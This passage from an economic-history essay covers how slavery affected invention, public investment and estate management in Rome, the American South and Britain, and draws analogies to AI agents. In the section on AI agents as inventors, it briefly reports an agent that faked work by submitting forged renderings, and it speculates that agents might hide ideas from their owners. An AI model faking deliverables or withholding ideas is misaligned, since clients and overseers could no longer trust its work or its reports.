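But he was wrong about them. In 1984 the Swedish scholar Örjan Wikander showed that the apparent medieval boom came from a change in what people wrote. Wilson explains in *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world* that most surviving Greek and Roman literature is poetry, history, drama and philosophy, whose authors had little reason to mention mills. Legal codes, saints' lives and monastic charters mention them often, but these became common only in the fourth and fifth centuries. No surviving literary work from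 the second and third centuries refers to a water mill, yet archaeologists have found more mills from those centuries than from any others. In the two decades after Wikander's study, the number of known sites tripled and the Roman peak became more pronounced.

Wilson concludes that people used water mills more intensively under the Roman Empire than in the five centuries after it. He rejects the explanation that Roman mills just survived better because stone buildings last longer than wooden ones. Many Roman mills in northern Europe were wooden too, archaeologists can identify a mill from its millstones alone, and rivers have had more time to wash away the older sites.

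Roman slaveholders evidently invested in machines that replaced muscle. In his 2002 article, Wilson argues that the Romans were using water power widely by the first century AD, when slavery was still pervasive in Italy. They used it in mining as well as for grinding grain. In northwestern Spain, miners released large volumes of water to collapse whole hillsides, then sorted the gold from the debris. At Barbegal in southern France, an aqueduct drove sixteen waterwheels at a single flour mill.

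The mills also show that the evidence of Roman contempt for craft work is unreliable. The writers who expressed that contempt belonged to the same small class that hardly ever mentioned mills. Their books show what educated Romans liked to say about labor, but they are poor evidence of what owners bought. Craftsmen had a different opinion of their work. Around 30 BC a baker named Eurysaces, probably a former slave, built himself a large tomb in Rome and covered it with scenes of his bakery, including an animal-driven machine for kneading dough.

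Greene (2000), in *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world*, rebutted Finley at length, largely with archaeological finds unknown to Finley. Greene thought it more useful to treat the period as the maturing of the European Iron Age than to ask why it produced no industrial revolution. The spread of iron made farming more productive and large buildings possible. Flohr adds glassblowing, which craftsmen in Syria or Judea discovered in the first century BC. Glass had been rare and expensive, but by the end of the first century AD ordinary households in Roman cities owned it. Concrete spared builders from cutting stones to an exact shape. Wealthy Romans were also interested in useful knowledge. After the destruction of Carthage, the Senate ordered a Latin translation of a Carthaginian farming manual.

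Two stories about emperors have played a large part in this debate. In one, an inventor shows Tiberius unbreakable glass, and Tiberius has him executed for fear that it will lower the price of gold, silver and copper. In the other, an engineer offers Vespasian a cheap way to haul columns up to the Capitol. Vespasian rewards him well but doesn't use the device, saying that he must be allowed to feed the common people. Finley took both stories as evidence of hostility to invention. Flohr points out that both inventors expected a reward, and that Tiberius executes his because he understands what the glass would do. Vespasian wanted to protect the wages of free workers, so his story isn't about slavery, and a ruler who fears unemployment can turn down a machine in a country that has no slaves.

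Finley's critics have not won on every point. Flohr (2021), in *Innovation and invention*, finds that, apart from water power, innovation in Roman manufacturing mostly improved goods rather than making them more plentiful. Spinning and weaving, which took an enormous amount of time, hardly became more productive. Farming changed mainly through larger estates and better organization. The ancient historian Walter Scheidel argues that the Romans mostly absorbed and spread techniques from the Greek-speaking East, and that this was not enough for sustained growth in income per head. But slavery is a poor explanation for the lack of progress in textiles, because free women did much of the spinning in their own homes.

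Rome can also be called slow only by comparison with other societies, and slow adoption was normal before the Industrial Revolution, with or without slaves. In 2020 the historian Taco Terpstra compared Roman technology with that of medieval Europe and imperial China. China produced a stream of inventions for some sixteen centuries, including printing, the blast furnace and the spinning wheel, according to *Rapid Invention, Slow Industrialization, and the Absent Entrepreneur in Medieval China*. It is not on Finley's list of slave societies, yet it did not industrialize first. Medieval Europeans used water power for industry more than the Romans did, for example in metalworking and in fulling (pounding woven cloth to thicken it). But *The Myth of Mills Bridging Antiquity and Medieval Innovation* (2025) notes that major textile cities were slow to adopt fulling mills and that some regions kept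 to older methods of metalworking until the fifteenth century.

The historian Bret Devereaux doubts that Rome could have industrialized at all. The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?* summarizes his view that Britain followed a very specific path, with coal mines that needed pumping, steam engines to pump them, and a textile industry ready to use the engines too. Rome had none of these, so on this view freeing every slave in the empire would not have produced a steam engine.

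Rome did not stagnate, and societies with far less slavery did not industrialize either, so the claim that slavery caused Roman stagnation fails. Slavery may still have slowed the mechanization of some kinds of work, but nobody has been able to measure the effect. Roman writers looked down on manual work, and this contempt probably kept some clever men out of workshops, but it did not keep owners from paying for machines that others had designed.

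### Slaves who improved their work

In the 60s AD, the philosopher Seneca listed some inventions from his lifetime: windowpanes that let in clear light, baths with heating pipes in the walls, and a shorthand quick enough to keep up with a speaker. He dismissed them as the work of the lowest slaves. The passage supports Schiavone's point about contempt, but it also suggests that slaves did some of the inventing.

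Rihll (2008), in *Slavery and Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts*, explains why Greek and Roman slaves might have invented things. Many worked in manufacturing and services, at jobs that took skill or care. Owners couldn't easily get careful work by beating people, so they relied more on training and rewards. The greatest reward was freedom, or manumission. A Roman slave could often keep some earnings and eventually buy freedom, so a slave who found a way to produce more had a reason to use it.

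The reward depended on owners keeping their promises, and an owner could legally take back an offer of freedom. Finley thought that owners generally honored such offers because slavery would have been much less profitable otherwise, but Elster objected that this reason applies less to small owners. An owner of a hundred slaves who cheats one of them shows the other ninety-nine that effort is pointless, while an owner of one slave has nobody else to discourage and can cheat him with little harm to himself, leaving other owners to maintain slaves' trust in the system. Rihll's incentive should therefore have worked best in large households and workshops, unless custom or law restrained small owners too.

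Rihll also argues that slavery spread techniques. War and trade took people with different skills across borders they would never have crossed willingly and concentrated them in large cities. Where free people seldom moved, she writes, slavery was "perhaps the main agent of technology transfer and innovation." That fits with *Urban Heterogeneity and Technological Innovation in the Roman Empire* (Flohr 2023), which associates several important Roman innovations with the very mixed populations of central Italy. But the conquests that supplied the slaves also opened trade routes and attracted free migrants, so it is hard to say how much slavery contributed. If the enslaved people had come as free immigrants instead, they might have taught the same techniques without losing their homes and families.

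Rihll's argument is persuasive for skilled work in cities, but not for the silver mines, where a slave could hardly hope to buy his freedom. Even in the workshops, owners got improvements by moving away from pure coercion. They let slaves keep money and promised them freedom, which gave them some of the incentives of a free worker. Slaves in the antebellum South had much less of these incentives. Manumission was rarer there, and several states made it harder still in the decades before the Civil War.

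### Ned's plow

The case of Ned, an enslaved blacksmith in Mississippi, shows what American slavery did to inventors. In the 1850s he invented a plow that harnessed two plows together, so that one worker with two horses could do what had taken four workers and four mules. His owner, a planter and lawyer named Oscar Stuart, applied for a patent in 1857. The magazine site HistoryNet describes what happened to the application.

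US law required an inventor to swear that the device was his own creation. Stuart could not swear to this, because he hadn't invented the plow and had named Ned in the application. Ned could not take the oath, because the government did not regard a slave as a citizen. The Patent Office refused the patent, and Stuart appealed to the secretary of the interior, who asked Attorney General Jeremiah Black for his opinion. Black agreed with the Patent Office that no one could patent a slave's invention, however new and useful. He added that a patent issued to the master would not protect him in court against people who copied the machine.

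Stuart was outraged, and wrote to a Mississippi senator that a master had the same right to the products of a slave's mind as to the products of his hands, and that refusing the master a patent discriminated against one kind of property. By the logic of slaveholding, he had a point. The law let owners sell or mortgage Ned as property, but it granted patents only to people and had no way to treat property as the author of an idea.

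Jefferson Davis, then a senator from Mississippi, had met the same obstacle. His brother Joseph owned a man named Benjamin Montgomery, who had designed a boat propeller with angled blades. Davis applied for a patent on his brother's behalf and later in Montgomery's name, and the patent office refused both times. In 1861, as president of the Confederacy, Davis had its patent law changed so that slaveholders could patent their slaves' inventions, but the law still gave the inventors nothing.

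The importance of the patent rule is easy to overstate. The examiner in Stuart's case mentioned only a few similar applications, all from 1857, and Stuart went ahead without a patent. He opened a factory in 1860 and advertised the plow as the invention of a slave, which one satisfied customer took as proof that slavery did not stunt the mind. But the rule does affect how to read the patent statistics. Mao and Wang used counts of Southern farm patents to argue that slavery discouraged labor-saving inventions. Those counts leave out anything that owners honestly attributed to the people they enslaved, including Ned's plow, which saved three workers out of four.

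Montgomery's career shows how much depended on the owner. Joseph Davis had read the utopian reformer Robert Owen and believed people worked better when they were governed less. After Montgomery tried to escape, Davis talked with him and let him use his library. Montgomery learned to survey land, repair levees, draw architectural plans and run the steam-powered cotton gin, and he eventually managed the plantation's cotton sales. Few enslaved people had an owner who allowed this much, and Davis could have changed his mind at any time.

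Free Black inventors could get patents, and slaveholders used their work. Norbert Rillieux, a free man of color from New Orleans, patented a sugar-refining process in the 1840s that saved a lot of fuel by using the steam from one pan of boiling juice to heat the next. Louisiana planters installed it. Planters in the British Caribbean had been buying machinery for decades. The historian Richard Sheridan describes how they improved the rollers that crushed the cane and the furnaces that boiled the juice, and later added steam engines, while enslaved gangs still dug cane holes with hoes. Cane spoils soon after cutting, so a faster mill let an owner get more sugar from the same field gangs. As with cotton seed, owners wanted technology that made their slaves' work more valuable.

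### Reasons to keep an idea secret

In 1841, kidnappers sold Solomon Northup, a free Black man from New York, into slavery in Louisiana. In his memoir, *Twelve Years a Slave* (1853), he tells how his first owner there, William Ford, paid to have lumber hauled overland from his sawmill. Northup had moved timber by raft on a canal in New York, and he proposed floating the lumber down a creek instead. Ford's foreman thought the plan absurd, but Ford let Northup try it, and it worked. Northup won much praise, but when Ford ran into debt soon afterward, he sold Northup to a carpenter who tried to kill him.

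Northup lacked standing, meaning the authority to change how the work was done. If Ford had listened to the foreman, he would have kept sending the lumber by land. Northup also had no claim to a reward, because every dollar the raft saved belonged to Ford. A worker can have one of these problems without the other. Ned's owner was eager to use his idea, which gave Ned something close to standing, but no one recorded any reward for him. Benjamin Bradley, a slave who built a steam engine in Maryland in the 1840s, couldn't patent it, but he sold it and bought his freedom with the money.

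Slaves also had reasons to withhold effort and ideas. Northup writes that on a new cotton picker's first day, the driver whipped him to make him pick as fast as he could. The cotton was weighed that evening, and that weight became his daily quota. Suppose a picker finds a hand motion that lets her pick a fifth more with the same effort. If she shows it to the overseer, her quota goes up by a fifth, but if she hides it, she can meet the old quota with less effort.

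Frederick Law Olmsted, a Northern journalist who toured the South in the 1850s, thought that careless work led to heavier tools. In Virginia he saw farm tools so heavy that he guessed they made the work at least a tenth harder, and his hosts told him that slaves would ruin anything lighter. Olmsted disliked slavery and was repeating what owners said. A slave who broke a hoe may have been protesting, exhausted or unlucky, and slaveholders could not easily tell which.

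Withheld effort can't have been decisive everywhere, since daily cotton picking rose about fourfold in sixty years. But while an overseer could weigh the cotton a worker picked, he couldn't know what ideas she kept to herself. Force was therefore much better at extracting labor than suggestions. This is the most convincing part of the old argument that slavery hurt invention, and it holds even if owners were neither stupid nor contemptuous. The effect is almost impossible to measure, because a successfully hidden improvement leaves no record.

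### AI agents as inventors

An AI agent will look for a better method when someone asks it to, without needing the hope of freedom as an incentive. Agents can already do some of this work. Epoch AI tested them on tasks that included planning research projects.

Asking an agent for improvements is also cheap. If each request costs $12, a firm could have an agent study one of its processes and propose an improvement a hundred times for $1,200. If only one of the proposals worked and it saved $5,000 a year, the search would pay for itself within three months, provided that finding the good one didn't cost too much. Finding it is often harder than getting the proposals. A computer can test whether a program is faster in minutes, but testing a new variety of cotton takes a growing season.

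So the lack of reward doesn't stop an agent from looking for improvements, though it gave slaves little reason to share them. It is less clear whether agents would deliberately withhold ideas. The agent that submitted forged renderings for a 3D modeling job was faking work, not hiding an idea, but a client would have trouble noticing either. If agents did withhold ideas, those ideas would never reach the owners, just as slaves' ideas never reached the overseer.

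Workers' lack of authority to make changes is the obstacle most likely to carry over to AI. A strictly obedient agent can change only what its owner lets it change, so it will go on copying records between two databases even if it could work out that merging them would be better. A manager can ask it for suggestions, and unlike Northup's fellow pickers, it has no quota to fear. But someone with authority still has to read and judge its answer. Ford's foreman dismissed a good suggestion because he knew nothing about rafts.

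An AI developer can let its own models use its computers freely to test thousands of ideas for building better models. A hospital or city government that rents agents can't let them reorganize its work as freely, because mistakes there hurt people and many of the rules are laws. Invention might therefore speed up enormously in software and mathematics but much less in the places where most people work.

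Owners of AI agents now face something like Stuart's problem under patent law. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor. Someone who uses AI as a tool while working out an invention can still apply for a patent. But if an agent conceives the whole invention, its owner can't truthfully claim to have invented it, and the agent can't apply. The owner can still sell the product, as Stuart sold Ned's plow, but may have to rely on secrecy or speed to stay ahead of imitators. That would favor developers and large firms, which can keep a method on their own computers, over a small manufacturer whose competitors can buy the machine and take it apart.

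Contempt for work seems less likely to carry over from slavery to AI labor. A free man who did a slave's job in Rome or Mississippi risked looking like a slave. No degraded class of people does an AI agent's work, so no one needs to fear being mistaken for one of them. Someone who does by hand what an agent could do may look wasteful or old-fashioned, but neighbors often admire people who cook meals, sew clothes or build furniture that they could buy more cheaply.

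A society can keep inventing even if its owners don't. Romans got clear windows and heated baths in Seneca's lifetime, and Seneca enjoyed them but didn't respect the people he credited with inventing them. The wealthy influenced what others invented because they paid for it. Fishponds, a recent innovation, improved the dinners of the rich, and one villa reportedly sold for four million sesterces because of them. Meanwhile, spinners kept working much as their grandmothers had. If AI agents do most of the inventing, their owners will probably have a similar influence. Medicines, algorithms and machines could improve faster than ever in the ways their owners find interesting or profitable, and the public would benefit from many of these improvements.

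Obedient labor can make an inventive owner more productive. Henry Vick could try far more cotton plants because he forced enslaved people to do the picking and sorting. A scientist with a thousand agents has the same advantage on a larger scale. But Vick still had to know cotton well enough to spot a promising plant, and he decided what to try next. If agents can also decide what to try, an owner who wants inventions has less practical reason to learn to invent.

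## Owners who have little reason to invest in other people

Employers who depend on free workers have to attract them, and often gain when they are healthy and educated, whereas slaveholders could force people to come and make them stay. Gavin Wright argues that this changed what slaveholders were willing to pay for, and that free Southerners ended up with fewer roads, towns and schools than Northerners.

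### Wealth that could move

Most of a Northern farmer's wealth was in land, which he couldn't take with him. Its price rose when new neighbors bid for it, when a canal made it cheaper to ship wheat, and when a school attracted families. A planter's wealth was mostly in slaves, and if his county declined, he could sell them elsewhere or march them to Mississippi, where they would be worth as much as before.

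Suppose a farmer and a planter are each worth $20,000. The farmer's wealth is all in land, while the planter has $5,000 in land and $15,000 in slaves. A railroad would raise local land prices by a fifth, and each man would pay $2,000 in taxes to build it. The farmer's land would gain $4,000, so he would come out $2,000 ahead. The planter's land would gain only $1,000, so he would lose $1,000 overall and oppose the railroad.

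Northern landowners and city merchants wanted projects like the Erie Canal, according to Wright's article in Behavioral Scientist. New York approved the canal in 1817, and its success led other states to copy it. Planters didn't need to attract settlers, because the people they enslaved cleared the land. Large plantations also grew much of their own food, so there was less trade to support nearby farms and towns.

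Planters cared more about the price of slaves. Conversable Economist's *Slavery and the History of US Economic Growth* (2020) recounts Wright's example of Mississippi's 1861 convention, which voted 84 to 14 to leave the Union, then 66 to 13 against reopening the African slave trade. New captives would have lowered the value of the people slaveholders already owned. Southern politicians also resisted public works in other regions. Between 1838 and 1860, presidents vetoed seven bills to improve rivers and harbors, and Wright blames Southern opposition.

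The New York Review of Books, reviewing Wright's *Old South, New South*, objects that slaveholders also owned the best land. A planter with $5,000 in land gains as much from a railroad as a farmer with $5,000 in land, even if the planter also owns slaves. Wright's argument therefore needs another step. One possibility is taxation. Planters paid most of the South's property taxes, so a planter like the one in the example might have paid more for a railroad than his land gained in value. Another is that a planter with worn-out soil could move his whole workforce to better land instead of improving the place he was in, while a farmer could move only his family.

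Emancipation is a partial test of whether owning slaves discouraged investment, because planters lost their slaves but kept their land. Wright argues that this turned them from "laborlords" into landlords, who wanted towns, railroads and factories nearby. From 1879 the South's industrial output, minus the cost of materials, grew by about 6 percent a year for fifty years. But slaveholding states could evidently build railroads when their leaders wanted them. Francis points out that Southern railroads expanded rapidly in the 1850s and that construction slowed after abolition. Virginia's government also began a development program in the 1850s that imitated the Midwest.

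The new landlords were also much more interested in developing land than in educating workers. They still wanted cheap farm labor, and they supported the Southern legislatures that cut funding for Black schools around 1900. Owning land gave them a reason to want railroads, but not to educate sharecroppers, who might then leave for better jobs.

### The border in 1860

Land prices can show whether slavery made a place more or less attractive. Workers and capital can leave a badly run county, but land can't, so the landowner bears much of the loss. Bleakley and Rhode (2024), in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, extended Tocqueville's comparison of Ohio and Kentucky to the whole border between free and slave states, from Delaware to Missouri. They used the 1860 census to estimate how much land prices, population and wages changed at the border, after allowing for gradual changes across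 the map. They did this for the counties touching the border, a second group just behind them, and all counties within 150 miles and within 300 miles of it.

In the counties along the border between slave and free states, an acre of farmland was about 37 percent cheaper on the slave side, measured in logarithms, or about 31 percent in ordinary terms. When Bleakley and Rhode adjusted for location, the gap grew to about 55 percent. In theory, legal slavery should have raised land prices, because a landowner in Kentucky could farm in every way that one in Ohio could and could also use forced labor. Farmers on the slave side had also cleared less of their land. For every thousand acres, the slave side had about 6 more nonwhite residents than the free side but 40 fewer white ones, and its rural population was about half as dense.

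Natural differences don't seem to explain these gaps. Adjusting for soil, climate, rivers and ancient glaciers changed the results little. When Bleakley and Rhode drew imaginary borders 50 miles north and south of the real one, most of the gaps disappeared.

Free workers also earned about 10 percent more on the slave side, although food and lodging cost about the same. The wage figures are less reliable than the land figures because most of the Ohio records are lost, and Bleakley and Rhode had to fill the gap with state data from 1857. If the slave side had simply been less productive, employers there would have paid less for both land and labor. Land was cheaper there but wages were higher, which suggests that free people disliked living there and had to be paid extra to come.

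A small difference in wages can have a large effect on a landowner's income. Suppose a farm earns $100, of which $70 goes to workers, $25 to the landowner and $5 to other costs. If wages rise by 10 percent and the farm keeps the same workers, labor costs $77 and the landowner gets $18, or 28 percent less. Bleakley and Rhode attribute most of the remaining gap in farm values to fewer buildings and less cleared land. Within 150 miles of the border, farms on the slave side were only about 2 to 5 percent less productive for the labor, land and capital they used, and even that difference could be due to chance.

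Migrants' choices fit this explanation. Among household heads who had moved to the border counties, 69 percent of those from more distant Northern states lived on the free side, as did 59 percent of those from more distant Southern states. Some migrants feared slave revolts, and some thought slavery degraded all manual work. White men who owned no slaves could also be made to serve on the patrols that stopped enslaved people from moving about at night. One complained in a letter to Hinton Helper, a Southern critic of slavery: "Why should I thus be deprived of sleep that the slaveholder may slumber?" But avoiding slavery didn't always mean sympathizing with the enslaved. Congressman David Wilmot wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories so that white men could work there without associating with Black people.

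The border results support Wright's conclusion better than his explanation. Much of the border ran along rivers that people on both banks could use, so a shortage of canals and railroads can't account for much of the gap. Taxes were lower on the slave side relative to wealth, and its schools even had about 70 percent more money per enrolled pupil. But those schools were farther apart, and across the South only about 40 percent of white children attended school, compared with more than 60 percent in the North. Bleakley and Rhode compare two whole systems of law and politics, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the kind of wealth planters held.

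### Why landowners didn't abolish slavery

If slavery depressed land prices, some landowners should have wanted to end it. Cassius Clay, a Kentucky politician who opposed slavery, said the only compensation he would ask for abolition was "the enhanced value of my land." Bleakley and Rhode (2025) estimate the possible gain in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, a set of slides for a later talk. The gap in land value at the border was about $8 for every acre in a county, and about 5.5 enslaved people lived on each thousand acres. If abolition had closed the gap, land values would have risen by about $1,450 for each person freed, compared with an average slave price of $778.

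That estimate is much too simple. Many of the settlers who would have raised land prices in Kentucky might otherwise have gone to Ohio, and if every slave state had abolished slavery at once, all of them would have competed for the same migrants. In a 2022 draft, Bleakley and Rhode made the more modest claim that the land value lost near the border was about as large as the value of the slaves held there.

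Even if the larger estimate were right, the gains and losses would have gone to different people. If the gap of about $11 per acre of farmland had closed, a planter with 200 acres and ten slaves would have gained $2,200 on his land but lost $7,780 in slaves. A neighbor with the same acreage and no slaves would have gained $2,200 and lost nothing. Landowners as a group could therefore have profited from abolition even as it ruined the men who dominated Southern legislatures.

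### Evidence that slavery raised land values

Francis draws the opposite conclusion from the land prices, because farm values in the former slave states fell after abolition. Bleakley and Rhode consider this a poor test because the war destroyed so much and emancipation disrupted farming. Their objection is reasonable for 1870 but less convincing for 1900, when the counties that had held the most slaves were still behind.

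In his second experiment, Francis estimated the effect of legal slavery at 50 separate points along the border, leaving out the counties that touched it. Bleakley and Rhode had instead pooled long stretches of the border. At many points Francis found no statistically significant effect. The clearest negative effects were along Virginia's border with Ohio and Pennsylvania and in northeastern Missouri. Western Virginia had its own problems, though, because planters in the east of the state had long dominated the legislature. But each of Francis's estimates relies on fewer counties than a pooled one, so a real effect could easily be statistically insignificant at a single point.

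Francis then added the share of each county's population that was enslaved. With this included, legal slavery appeared to lower farm values along much more of the border, while a larger enslaved share appeared to raise them. He concludes that permitting slavery made land less valuable, but that the profits from using slaves generally made up for this. The second conclusion is doubtful because planters took slaves to places where the land was already good, so some of the value that Francis credits to slavery may have come from the soil.

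Both sides find that free people paid less for land where slavery was legal, other things being equal, but they disagree about whether the Deep South would have attracted free settlers without slavery. Francis thinks it wouldn't have, because malaria was common and growing a bushel of corn there took six hours of work, compared with two in the Midwest. Wright replies, in effect, that free people did grow cotton once they could get it to market. After the Civil War, when merchants and railroads reached the Piedmont, the hilly country east of the Appalachians, white farmers there became the largest source of new cotton. But the Piedmont was healthier than the lowland plantations, so its history doesn't show whether free settlers would have come to Mississippi.

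Timing is another problem for Bleakley and Rhode. They report a sparser rural population on the slave side as early as 1790. Francis reran the analysis in *P-Values on the Free-Slave State Border* and found a statistically significant gap only from 1840. In the late eighteenth century, the Philadelphia physician and politician Benjamin Rush described Pennsylvania farmers moving south for easier soil and milder winters, apparently undeterred by slavery. Free people's aversion to slave states may have grown as the political conflict over slavery did.

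### Slave wealth and British industry

Slaveholders in Britain had a very different effect on their neighbors. Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, estimate that by 1833, when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire, wealth from slavery had raised British national income by 3.5 percent and local income by more than 40 percent in the places most involved in slavery. The national gain equaled about a decade's growth in income per head at the time.

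Parliament compensated the owners and gave the enslaved nothing. The compensation records list about 25,000 claimants and show where in Britain slaveholders lived. Heblich and colleagues divided England and Wales into 849 areas and found that those with more slaveholders had more cotton mills, more manufacturing workers and fewer farmworkers. But areas that were already prospering might have produced more investors in slavery. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used bad winds that had lengthened some slave voyages. On these voyages water ran out, disease spread, and more captives died. Traders who lost money this way were less likely to continue, so their families' home districts later had less slave wealth for reasons unrelated to the local economy. Those districts also industrialized less.

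Slave wealth went directly into mills. Of the fifteen founders of the firm that built the Great Western Cotton Works in Bristol, eight appear in the compensation records. The national figure of 3.5 percent is less certain than the local pattern, because it comes from a model in which the profits of slavery increase total investment and owners invest close to home. If owners would have put the same money into British industry without ever buying a plantation, slavery added less. Earlier economic historians thought the profits of the slave trade itself, around 0.5 percent of national income, were too small to matter much.

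British owners lived an ocean away from the people they enslaved. Heblich and colleagues stress that Britain therefore avoided the damage that slavery did to the labor market and institutions of the American South. A Bristol merchant could profit from a plantation in Jamaica, where the patrols and whippings took place. At home he still had free neighbors, hired free workers and owned property whose value depended on the town.

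British owners also had plenty else to invest in, including mills, canals and banks. But other opportunities weren't enough on their own to draw investment, since few Southern planters invested in factories even where these were very profitable. Ransom and Sutch argued that slave wealth took the place of other investment in the South, whereas in Britain it seems to have led to more of it. Location probably accounts for some of the difference, but so does slavery's much smaller share of the British economy. Comparing only Britain and the South can't show how much each factor mattered.

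### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. Companies and governments now invest in people partly because they need them to work, since companies profit from the staff they train and governments tax the earnings of people they educated as children. If AI could do almost all of this work more cheaply, Drago and Laine argue, powerful organizations would get their income from AI and lose much of their reason to invest in other people. As in the related argument about gradual disempowerment, this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what it was told.

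Competition from AI could make a government lose money on education that is still well worth its cost to the economy. Suppose a government spends $150,000 to educate a child, who then earns an extra $20,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government collects an extra $240,000, ignoring interest. If competition from AI cuts the graduate's extra earnings to $10,000 a year, the government collects only $120,000, which is $30,000 less than it spent. The education still adds $400,000 to the economy, but most of that goes to the graduate rather than the treasury.

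Drago and Laine expect companies to replace people from the bottom of the hierarchy upward, beginning with a freeze on junior hiring. A company hires novices partly for the work they will do in five or ten years. If it expects agents to do that work, novices are worth hiring only for what they can do today, and agents may already do that more cheaply. So although present agents still need people to work with them, a company could cut back on training long before agents are good enough to replace everyone.

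In Wright's account, the important feature of slavery was that an owner's wealth didn't depend on free people nearby. This is partly true of a firm that rents AI agents. It can expand without hiring anyone local, so it has less reason to care whether the town has good schools or affordable housing. Unlike a planter, though, it may still need local customers with money to spend, as a restaurant chain does even after automating its bookkeeping.

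A developer can copy a trained model to another country almost instantly, which makes the model even more mobile than a planter's slaves. But data centers are more like land, since they need power lines, water and local permission, so their owners have good reason to support investment in electricity. This doesn't give them a reason to support schools, because a large data center needs few workers once it is running. Postwar Southern landlords similarly wanted railroads but not educated sharecroppers.

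A cotton planter sold mostly to mills in Britain and the North, so his neighbors' poverty made little difference to him. An AI developer that sells to millions of households and businesses loses revenue if they can't pay. But this gives each developer only a weak reason to invest in its customers. If a developer spends $1 billion on schools and the graduates later spend more on AI, much of that extra money goes to its competitors.

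### Norway and the Gulf states

Drago and Laine compare AI with oil. A government funded by taxes has reason to make its people more productive, while one funded by oil sales needs little more than wells, pipelines and guards. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the bad results that often follow. Equatorial Guinea, a clear example, became one of Africa's richest countries per head after oil companies found large reserves in the 1990s, but Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that its government had spent heavily on construction and neglected clinics and schools.

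Norway kept investing in its people after it discovered a huge oil field in 1969. It was already a democracy with good schools and several other industries, and voters who already expected public services didn't let the government neglect people when oil made that possible. The government taxes oil profits at 78 percent and puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule adopted in 2001, it should on average spend only the fund's expected real return, now estimated at 3 percent a year. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their own earnings, and the state still pays for their universities.

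The Gulf monarchies are a harder case for the theory, because their citizens had much less power over the government. Even so, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates used oil money to provide citizens with free schooling, health care and many government jobs. The rulers didn't need most citizens' labor to produce oil, but they wanted citizens' loyalty. They have been less generous to foreigners, who make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the Emirates and do most of the work. A foreign worker's right to stay has traditionally depended on his employer. Citizenship has therefore predicted who receives public money in the Gulf better than economic usefulness has.

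Spending on schools doesn't guarantee that people learn much. In the 2022 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, Saudi Arabia averaged 389 points in mathematics and Norway 468. Students have less reason to study if they can expect a secure government job whatever they know. But most Saudis had no access to formal schooling before the oil boom, so the comparison with Norway can't show that oil lowered Saudi scores, and Saudi schools might have been worse without it.

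Studies of many countries also disagree. Thorvaldur Gylfason's *Natural Resources, Education, and Economic Development* (2001) found that countries with a larger share of their wealth in natural resources spent less of their income on education and sent fewer children to secondary school. Jean-Philippe Stijns's *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation* (2006) studied 102 countries and found that mineral wealth increased education. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure resource wealth. A poor country with one mine can have a large share of its wealth in minerals because it has little else, and its schools may be bad because it is poor. Stijns's result is the better guide to what happens when a country gets richer from resources, and it is evidence against the idea that resource wealth generally harms education.

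Unlike oil, AI might also make schooling cheaper, by tutoring students. In the earlier calculation, if the cost of educating a child fell from $150,000 to $100,000, the treasury's $120,000 would cover it again. AI may also raise the earnings of people who learn to use it well, which would give governments more reason to educate them. The curse would arise only if AI replaced most workers, but governments could then neglect far more people than in any oil state, where most people still work outside the oil industry.

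### Who loses first

Slavery did by far the most harm to the enslaved. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) estimates that emancipation raised their welfare by roughly 1,200 percent and national output by 9.1 percent, eliminated slaveholders' profits, and made free workers 0.7 percent worse off. Free workers nationwide therefore don't seem to have lost much from slavery. The losses from neglect fell mainly on Southern families who owned no slaves and had no school or railroad nearby.

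The owners did well for a long time before their neglect of settlers hurt them. A planter who opposed a railroad in 1840 saved on his taxes and saw no harm from it for twenty years. But the South's share of the population was shrinking. In 1790 the states south of Pennsylvania had half of the country's population, but by 1860 the slave states had 38 percent, and only 30 percent of its free people. This left slaveholders with fewer seats in the House of Representatives and then, in the Civil War, fewer soldiers.

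People who live on wages and own little would probably lose first, especially those looking for a first job. A firm that stopped hiring beginners would save money at once, but it might regret this years later if the price of AI agents rose or a government suspended access to them, as happened with Fable 5. By then its rivals would probably have stopped training people too, so it couldn't just hire the experienced staff it needed. AI developers would notice last, when their customers had less to spend.

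People who own part of the AI industry, directly or through a public fund like Norway's, would have some protection, because they would receive income from AI even if nobody needed their work. A family could spend its share on a tutor, but it couldn't fund a school, road or university alone. Those require many people to pay together, and the largest owners may prefer to buy more chips.

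## Managing work through overseers and agents

Owners of large slave estates usually left daily management to a hired overseer or to a slave they had put in charge of the others. The owner depended on this person, who knew much better what was happening in the fields and had different interests. Economists call this a principal-agent problem.

Suppose a farm produces 100 wagonloads of grain in a good year and 80 in a dry one. An overseer who steals 20 loads in a good year delivers 80, the same as an honest overseer in a dry year. An owner who lives on the farm knows whether it rained, but one who lives in Rome or London may have only the overseer's letters and accounts. People who manage AI agents now face a similar problem, because agents can produce work faster than anyone can check it.

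### Advice for Greek and Roman landowners

In Xenophon's *Economics*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, a landowner named Ischomachus tells Socrates that he trains his own bailiffs instead of buying men who already know the job. A bailiff who stands in for him, he explains, needs to know only what he knows. He wins their loyalty by giving them a share when the farm does well, and he finds that men who love money make good bailiffs because they quickly learn that diligence pays. But he says a careless owner can't teach anyone to be careful, and he has never met a bad master with good servants.

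In *De Agricultura*, written in the second century BC, the Roman statesman Cato advised owners to tour the farm, question the overseer the next day, and calculate for themselves how long the work should have taken. He expected excuses about sick slaves, runaways, bad weather and compulsory roadwork. If an owner expects 200 days of labor and the overseer has completed 150, blaming sickness for 30 of the missing days and rain for 20, the owner can ask a neighbor about the rain but has only the overseer's word about the sickness. Cato advised comparing the reported sickness with the amount of food the overseer had issued, because he thought sick slaves should be fed less.

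Two centuries later, Columella argued in his farming manual *De Re Rustica* that nothing helped a farm as much as its master's presence. He recommended buying land near town and telling the overseer to expect more visits than the owner planned to make. He wrote that people who bought estates overseas were leaving their property to their slaves within their own lifetimes. On such estates the slaves hired out the oxen, ploughed badly, charged the owner for more seed than they had sown, and stole grain during the threshing.

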